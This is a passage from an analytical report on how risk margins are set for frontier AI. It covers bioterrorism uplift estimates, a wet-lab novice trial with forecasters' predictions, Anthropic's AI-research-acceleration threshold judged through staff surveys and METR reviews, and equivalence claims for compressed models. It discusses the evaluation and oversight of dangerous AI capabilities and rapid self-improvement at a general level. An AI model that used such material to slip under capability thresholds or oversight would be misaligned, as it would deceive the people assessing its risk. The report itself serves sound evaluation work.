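More research would narrow some of these ranges. A laboratory trial can improve the estimate of how many graduates succeed, and supervised attempts to order dangerous DNA can show how well screening works. Neither would show how many people want to cause an epidemic. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information could do more on that question than outside researchers.

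### One broad question or six narrow ones

The survey's median forecast rises fivefold and Righetti's sevenfold, but these results support each other less than their similarity suggests. Righetti used the survey as a source for several of his parameters, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended his superforecasters because they had answered the survey well. The two studies also measured different risks. The survey covered any epidemic that people cause, including attacks by states and organised groups, but only if it killed more than 100,000 people. Righetti included smaller epidemics but counted only those caused by lone attackers, so he suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

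The two estimates look further apart on the one ability that both cover. The survey's median expert added 0.95 points of risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, while Righetti added about as much for a gain of 10 percentage points among graduates. Both could be right if most of the added risk comes from the first few percent of people who gain the ability. If the risk rises steadily, the survey supports a margin about five times as large as Righetti's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey in which forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial with a doubling of the risk.

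Righetti's method is more useful for setting a margin because readers can change the assumptions they dispute. Someone who doubts that easier attacks would tempt more people can undo the doubling in the table, which lowers the estimated risk with AI from 1.1% to about 0.7%. A survey respondent who gave 1.5% may have had the same doubt, but readers can't tell that from a single number. The survey's advantage is that its participants had not seen anybody else's estimates.

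### The case against numbers for rare, deliberate acts

Some specialists doubt that anyone should attach probabilities to terrorism. Past attacks are a poor guide because many attempts never become public. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least thirty times the rate of known incidents. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so an average over a quiet period can mislead.

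A deeper objection is that attackers, unlike floods, make choices. A would-be terrorist who hears that attacks are getting easier may well try something he had thought impossible. SaferAI left this effect out of its cyber models. Righetti allowed for it by doubling the rate of attempts in two groups, but he had no data to show whether two was the right factor, and a factor of ten would also have been hard to refute.

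People are also bad at telling very small probabilities apart. Few experts can say why they would expect an attack once in 1,000 years rather than once in 10,000. Righetti points out that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

Lohn's warning that a single probability can hide ignorance applies here too. He would have each expert give three numbers that add up to one, for evidence that the event will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who forecasts a 1.5% risk on firm evidence would answer 0.015, 0.985 and 0, while one who makes the same forecast knowing almost nothing might answer 0.00015, 0.00985 and 0.99. But a government deciding today whether to allow a model's release would still need a policy for handling ignorance, which these numbers don't provide.

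A developer that releases a model accepts some level of risk even if nobody estimates it. The estimates may still be good enough for coarse decisions. On Righetti's figures, there is a 95% chance that a 10-point gain among graduates would add more than 0.1 points to the yearly risk, so a government with a limit of 0.1 points could demand safeguards without a more exact estimate. For a 1-point gain, the range runs from a tenth of that limit to ten times it, which is too wide to show whether the added risk would exceed the limit.

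## The wet-lab trial: experts' expectations put to the test

The share of novices who can make a virus, with and without an AI model, is one of the few numbers in these calculations that researchers can measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a randomised trial that used a harmless virus. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known, so this is a rare case where experts' expectations of AI can be compared with a measurement.

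### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received no protocols, and their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI models.

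The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

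Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

The models looked more useful on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Across all participants, those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also did slightly better at every other task except cloning. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and people with models had a higher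 completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helped, but only modestly.

### What the result rules out

The interval excludes an uplift of 2.8 times, the top of the range that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial, but not an uplift of 2 times. The models of mid-2025 would therefore have passed under a rule with a margin of 2.8 but not under one with a margin of 2.

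The comparison with Anthropic's limit is loose, however. Anthropic compared average marks for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared the shares of people who finished a physical task. An AI model can write much of a plan itself, but it can't do the lab work. An unfinished cell culture also counts as a failure, whereas an incomplete plan still earns some marks.

A ratio for one task also differs from a ratio for the whole workflow, because gains multiply across tasks as they do across the stages of a cyber attack. A gain of 1.42 times at each of three independent tasks would be 2.9 times overall. Hong and colleagues estimate a lower ratio for the three core tasks together, 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), but that estimate comes from those particular tasks, including cloning, where people with models did no better.

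The people with AI models did 1.4 percentage points worse, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is a gain of about 5 points. The trial therefore rules out a gain of 10 points on the core tasks, which is the gain in Righetti's bioterrorism scenario, though his scenario involved influenza and a longer trial. The trial was far too small to rule out a gain of 1 point, the margin that his risk model implied for a government willing to accept an extra 0.1 points of yearly risk. Ruling out a gain that small would take about 7,600 people in each group, given that 6.6% succeeded unaided. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, writes in a commentary for METR that it cost $1.9 million with 153 participants.

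### What the forecasters expected

The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are their median forecasts for the share of people completing all three core tasks:

| | Without models | With models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

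The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the predictions furthest from the result, possibly because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn it.

The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the differences between the groups are noisy. None of its tests comparing one group with the rest was statistically significant, although the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and the virologists the highest in more than three quarters of its repeated resamples of the answers. It does not firmly conclude that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field, because the forecasts concern a single trial.

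The trial's result is noisy too. Five of the 76 people working without models succeeded, so the true success rate could be from about 3% to 14%, and the overall forecast of 12% may have been right. The forecasters more clearly overestimated the success rate with models. The range there is about 2% to 13%, which excludes the overall forecast of 27% and even the superforecasters' 16%.

The virologists' forecasts look better if we consider only uplift. They badly overestimated what novices could do in either group, but they expected AI to add 10 points, compared with 15 in the overall medians. An expert can therefore be wrong about the baseline and still be fairly useful on uplift, or the reverse. It's worth scoring the two separately before deciding whose opinion on a margin deserves more weight.

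Doctors have also expected too much of new treatments, and Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science. Gelman and colleagues' rule of thumb, which cuts an expected effect to a quarter, would have reduced the expected 15 points to just under 4, a gain the trial can't rule out. But even if this correction works for one generation of models, it may be dangerous to apply it to the next.

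### How expectations set the size of the trial

Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants before this survey, using pilot simulations of the three core tasks. Their assumptions were even more optimistic about AI than the forecasters were:

| Success rate without → with models | Assumed | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% |
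| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% |
| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% |

If success at each task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the assumed rates would give 13% and 31%. Hong and colleagues expected people who succeeded at cell culture to do better than average at virus production, which raised the figures to 18.8% and 40.4%. They needed about 75 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large.

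The experts were almost exactly right about cell culture without models but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They had assumed the largest gain, 27 points, would be in cloning, where the trial found no gain.

With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial would have needed about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

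The low success rates did much less harm to a rule-out test in percentage points. Success rates near zero vary less by chance than rates near 30%, so the standard error of the difference was 3.8 points, compared with about 7 under the original assumptions. A trial can be too small to show whether a model doubles a low success rate and still large enough to show that it doesn't add 10 points. Testers who expect a very low baseline therefore need to decide early whether their margin is a ratio or a difference.

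Active Site intends to repeat the trial with newer models. Meanwhile, researchers at SecureBio and RAND have reviewed the original participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found that bad advice was part of the problem. In the cloning task, 60 people with models got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. According to their notebooks, only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

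The cause of the failures matters for any forecast about the next trial. If poor manual skill had caused most of them, better models would prevent few of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, though only a new trial with new participants can test this.

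Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had already objected to treating inexperience as protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the people without AI or a teacher managed cell culture, which many had thought depended on tacit knowledge. But it also supports their opponents, since fewer than one in ten completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

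### From laboratory success to epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the forecasters the question on which a margin depends. They gave the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They then imagined that somebody had repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a particular result:

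| Share completing the core tasks with models | Median outbreak risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (against 5% without) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Between 5% and 25% laboratory success, each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 points of risk. A government that accepts at most 0.1 points of added risk would therefore set the margin at 0.1/0.02, or 5 points. This margin is more generous than the 1 point from Righetti's model, partly because the two trials differ in length and task. It is also almost exactly the upper bound from the 2025 trial, so a government using it would have had a borderline result, even though the people with AI did slightly worse than those without it.

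A fivefold rise in laboratory success roughly doubles the forecast risk. The simplest explanation is that most of the starting risk doesn't come from novices. Suppose accidents, states and trained biologists account for 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points, and novices for the other 0.1. If five times as many novices succeed, their contribution rises to 0.5 points and the total to 0.7%. If ten times as many succeed, the total is 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. Medians from 77 people don't divide up this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why a limit on uplift can't also serve as a limit on risk.

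Attackers also face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the steps as one continuous project, and none of them intended harm. Most forecasters thought success in the trial would be closely linked to the ability to make an influenza virus, but less closely linked to outbreaks.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the real results, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

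Between the two surveys, the forecasters' disagreement shrank much more than their median moved. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, a factor of 200, and the range was far narrower in the second. Since the forecasters saw the results and each other's answers at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from evidence and how much from conformity. Their new forecasts for future trials suggest some conformity. The median success rate with models was 7% for a repeat in 2026, and half of the forecasters were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. For 2030 the median was only 11%. The forecasters had earlier underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests, and here they may have stayed too close to the results they had just seen, 5.2% and 6.6%.

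The institute also looked at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards. Giving these people more weight would resemble Cooke's classical model, but the institute calls its cut-off arbitrary, and predicting a laboratory trial is a much narrower skill than predicting an epidemic. The trial showed that most forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help, but it couldn't test whether a 25% success rate corresponds to a 0.7% risk.

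Righetti writes in his commentary for METR that a measured baseline will help people better understand what a future gain of, say, 15 points would mean for policy. On the forecasters' figures, a gain of that size would add about 0.3 points to yearly risk, three times the limit in the example. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom suggested recording expectations about real-world implications before a study starts. The institute's survey does much of this, but it lacks a commitment from a developer or government to act on a stated result.

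### The same generation of models at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, the same month as Hong and colleagues' trial, found that AI helped novices a great deal. Participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of computer-based problems with either AI models or only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions under both conditions, and 47 with technical training mostly did one long coding task each.

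People with AI models were "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

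Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain the difference. The tasks more likely explain it. A person can do well on a written test by asking a good question and copying the answer, and models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 alone had scored 43.8%.

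In the laboratory, people also had to notice what was going wrong and describe it to the model. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a photograph, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. People may get more help from models with practice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning.

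The exception among the computer-based tasks was a long virology problem, on which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Everyone had received the scientific paper that explained the method, so they had less to look up with AI. The result is also hard to interpret because the instructions were missing a section and the models refused some requests.

Zhang and colleagues leave open how far their findings carry over to a laboratory. For now, a margin applies only to the test for which experts set it. The same models exceeded a margin of "twice as good" on tasks done at a computer, but the laboratory trial couldn't show whether they had reached it.

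### Novices or specialists

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. Trained people know what to ask a model and can spot wrong answers, so a better model is likely to help them first, and the danger may have existed for years by the time it helps novices. Past attackers also had training. People with advanced degrees worked on biological weapons for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior biodefence researcher. OpenAI's 2024 study also found larger gains among biologists than among students, though the biologists used a less restricted model.

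The usual reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. If one person in a million would try to cause an epidemic, a country of 300 million has 300 of them, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates probably include none. Righetti's model supports both sides. Without AI, biologists account for about three quarters of the yearly chance of a release. With AI, the risk from biologists doubles but makes up only about a fifth of the total, because so many other people have become capable. A trial of specialists is therefore the better early warning, while a trial of novices is a better guide to how bad things could get.

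Biologists and science graduates need different margins. On Righetti's figures, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among biologists adds about 0.006 points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. The limit of 0.1 points therefore allows a gain of about 17 points for biologists, compared with at most 3 for science graduates. A 17-point margin is fairly easy to test. If 20% of biologists succeed unaided and AI adds nothing, about 70 people in each arm of the trial would be enough.

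Finding 140 suitable biologists with weeks to spare is harder than finding beginners. Biologists also differ in skill much more than beginners do, so random assignment could easily put the better ones in one group. One way around this is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. In his commentary for METR, Righetti adds that success is harder to define when specialists work on something new, and that research with dangerous uses needs closer supervision. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now and, for the risks they can already measure, to run a large trial about every six months. Developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial.

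## AI research speed-up: when the experts are the developer's own staff

An outside virologist can judge how much an AI model would help someone make a virus, but outsiders find it harder to judge how much a model speeds up AI research, because most of the evidence is inside the companies that build the models. Developers set thresholds for this capability because a large speed-up could bring dangerous models before anyone can prepare safeguards for them. They mostly ask their own employees how close a model is to these thresholds.

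### A doubling of what?

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds of this kind. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic defined this as two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018–2024, in a single year. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold growth a year, so the threshold was roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35) in one year. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that there was no "bright line" where the risk became concerning.

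The 2026 policy keeps the factor of two but measures it from a different baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the current threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a year in which AI capabilities improve as much as they would in two years at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

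Doubling each researcher's productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose progress grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power. If computing power stays the same, researchers have to become four times as productive to double the pace. If the exponent on labour is three quarters instead of one half, they have to become about 2.5 times as productive. An employee can at best estimate her own productivity, so somebody has to convert her estimate into a rate of progress.

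### From four researchers to eighteen

For Claude Opus 4, four members of Anthropic's technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. They estimated how much it raised their productivity and said whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic would treat the lower threshold as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median productivity boost was below 3 times. None of the four said yes, but Anthropic mentioned only "some productivity gains" and published no median, so readers could not check the second condition. The limit of 3 times is close to Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times for biological attack plans, but independent graders marked those plans, whereas the staff judged their own work.

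Anthropic repeated the survey for later models, with changes:

| Model | Staff asked | Thought it could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic's automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | 0 | Well below the limits on most |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | 0 | Roughly at the limits |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 after follow-up, but one never answered directly | Mostly too easy to be informative |

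The staff survey became more important as the tests became less informative. For Opus 4, it only supported a conclusion that the test scores already suggested. For Opus 4.5, the scores no longer ruled out the threshold, and Anthropic relied partly on the survey. By Opus 4.6, the survey was the main evidence.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for surveying its own staff. It expects models to solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can, while still failing at work that takes weeks or depends on colleagues. It thought Opus 4.5 would lose coherence over several weeks and lack a junior researcher's judgement. People who use a model every day are likely to notice such failings, which a test of two-hour tasks cannot measure. The 18 people surveyed were among the model's heaviest users, so they were probably the people at the company most likely to find out if it could do a colleague's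 job.

They agreed less about their own productivity. Their median estimate was that AI had doubled it, but a few very high answers raised the mean to more than three times. With a limit of three times, the model would have passed on the median but failed on the mean.

The survey was still thin evidence. If half of Anthropic's researchers had thought Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague, four people picked at random would all have said no about one time in sixteen. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes more serious problems with the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic asked whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen people had put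 the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result.

Five of the sixteen did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This resembles the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol, but IDEA's facilitators ask everyone to reconsider, while Anthropic went back only to the people with worrying answers. METR (2026) also objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

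METR wanted a larger survey, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow, because progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose what to study. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

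Critics have also questioned the productivity estimates. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure for Mythos, a later and stronger model. It asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. It suggests that Anthropic either publish the considered views of named senior staff on a precisely defined quantity or say so if it thinks the survey means little. If labour and computing power count equally, a real fourfold gain would be enough to double the pace of research.

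### Feeling faster and producing more

A randomised trial METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the effect.

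| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' prediction | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured slowdown had a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers did the work themselves and still thought AI had helped. A developer who believes a task took 20% less time with AI thinks she worked 1.25 times as fast as usual. She actually worked at 0.84 times her usual speed, so she overestimated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error in the Opus 4.5 survey would reduce the median gain from 2 times to 1.3, though nobody knows whether the error is the same for better models and different work.

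The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI. When METR (2026) repeated it with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. People who gain the most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

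Thresholds that compare progress with and without AI become harder to apply as staff come to depend on the tools. Fewer staff can say how long their work would take without AI, and they may also get out of practice. Suppose a task took 10 hours before AI and takes 5 hours with it, a twofold speed-up. If the same person is now out of practice and would need 12 hours without AI, the speed-up has risen to 2.4 times, although she produces no more than before. Anthropic would do well to record how long its staff take to do some tasks without AI while they still can.

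A later METR survey asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. They estimated a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work (*METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier*, 2026). They may spend the saved time on tasks that were barely worth doing, or on checking what the AI has written. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time of the trial in which developers were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so the trial does not prove the respondents wrong. METR (2026) says there are tentative reasons to think the estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

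Counting output avoids relying on staff's memory, but experts still have to judge how much that output contributes to research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple version of such a calculation, research grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the research. With the fourth root, it gives only 1.7 times.

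### The threshold in November 2026

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

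METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. A company that makes 1.97 years' progress in a year is 11 days short of a doubling, a gap far too small to measure. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. If Anthropic had applied the logic of a rule-out test, an estimate of 1.97 would not have placed it below the threshold.

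METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The interval includes 2, so the data could neither rule out a doubling nor establish one.

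METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which is the progress that would have been made without significant help from AI. Staff were already using AI tools in 2024 and 2025. If those tools had sped up progress by a tenth, METR's 1.9 would become about 2.1 on the policy's baseline.

The cause of the acceleration matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique of that kind can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration,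 or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Even with eleven weeks of access, METR had to rely on expert judgement for this number.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. But he calls that a naive extrapolation and says the estimates could be wrong.

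Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company had warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that it had already been late to notice one before. The determination of 10 November rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what Anthropic has observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card assesses a single model and the determination concerns where the research is heading.

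A threshold that takes expectations into account is better than one based only on results. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built the model, and by the time they show that the pace has doubled, the next model may be nearly finished. But Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Outsiders therefore cannot later check whether the forecast was right, although they could check the virologists' forecasts for the wet-lab trial.

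### Experts with a stake in the answer

An employee who says a model has crossed a threshold may be creating work for her colleagues or delaying a release. Anthropic told people taking the Opus 4.6 survey that their answers were one of its main inputs in deciding whether to rule the threshold out, and the key table concerned abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thinks such wording could have nudged people towards low answers. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic strongly pressured the five people it contacted, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

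The company also has reasons to want high answers, because "four times as productive" is good advertising both for Claude, which it sells to programmers, and for the shares it is preparing to sell. Employees' answers may therefore be biased upward or downward depending on what they think a question is for, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot remove the bias.

Lowering the stakes of the threshold decision may help. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached AI R&D-4. Anthropic would therefore have less to gain from deciding that a borderline model was below the threshold. The 2026 policy ties further plans to the acceleration threshold, including recording critical development work and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by both staff and AI systems.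 It also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Outside reviewers are less exposed to these pressures, but they depend on the developer for access. During METR's review of the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. By the autumn, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR took no payment for the later study, apart from free use of Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. The redactions still prevent readers from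 checking much of METR's case themselves.

An outside organisation could also run the staff surveys, collecting answers anonymously and as percentages. It could ask employees to predict things they will soon learn, such as how long their current projects will take or how the next model will score on a test. It could then give more weight to those who predict well, as in Cooke's classical model. Anthropic would have to publish only how accurate its staff had been, not the projects or scores.

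## Language-model studies that set the margin without asking experts

Anthropic at least asked people for their judgement, even if its surveys had faults. Researchers who compare language models usually choose a margin themselves or state none, even when they want to conclude that two models are equally good or equally safe.

### Sixteen claims and no margin

Developers often compress a language model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They then tend to describe the smaller version as "near-lossless" or its loss of quality as negligible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. One was ineligible because its source did not contain the sentence attributed to it. None of the other 16 sources had declared a numerical margin in advance.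 Ten made the claim only in words, such as "matches" or "negligible". Six gave a figure, but it was always a result measured afterwards, such as the share of the original's score that the compressed model kept.

A measured result can't serve as a margin, because developers who call a loss of 1.3 points negligible after measuring it might well have said the same of 1.8. Singh ran into this problem during the audit. The plan was to check whether each test was large enough for the source's own margin, or for a margin of 2 points if the source had none. No source had set a margin, but for a time Singh used the largest loss each had reported rather than 2 points, which raised the number of tests that looked too small from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading, and the number went back to one.

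With a margin of 2 points, ten of the eleven claims that Singh could check rested on large enough tests, and the eleventh was borderline. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the field. The 2-point margin is a convention, which Singh describes as the one "the field implicitly uses".

Two models can also have the same score and behave differently. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed version. The scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct.

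The size of the test depends on how often this happens. If m is the margin and c the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and the models are equally good overall, Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × c/m²

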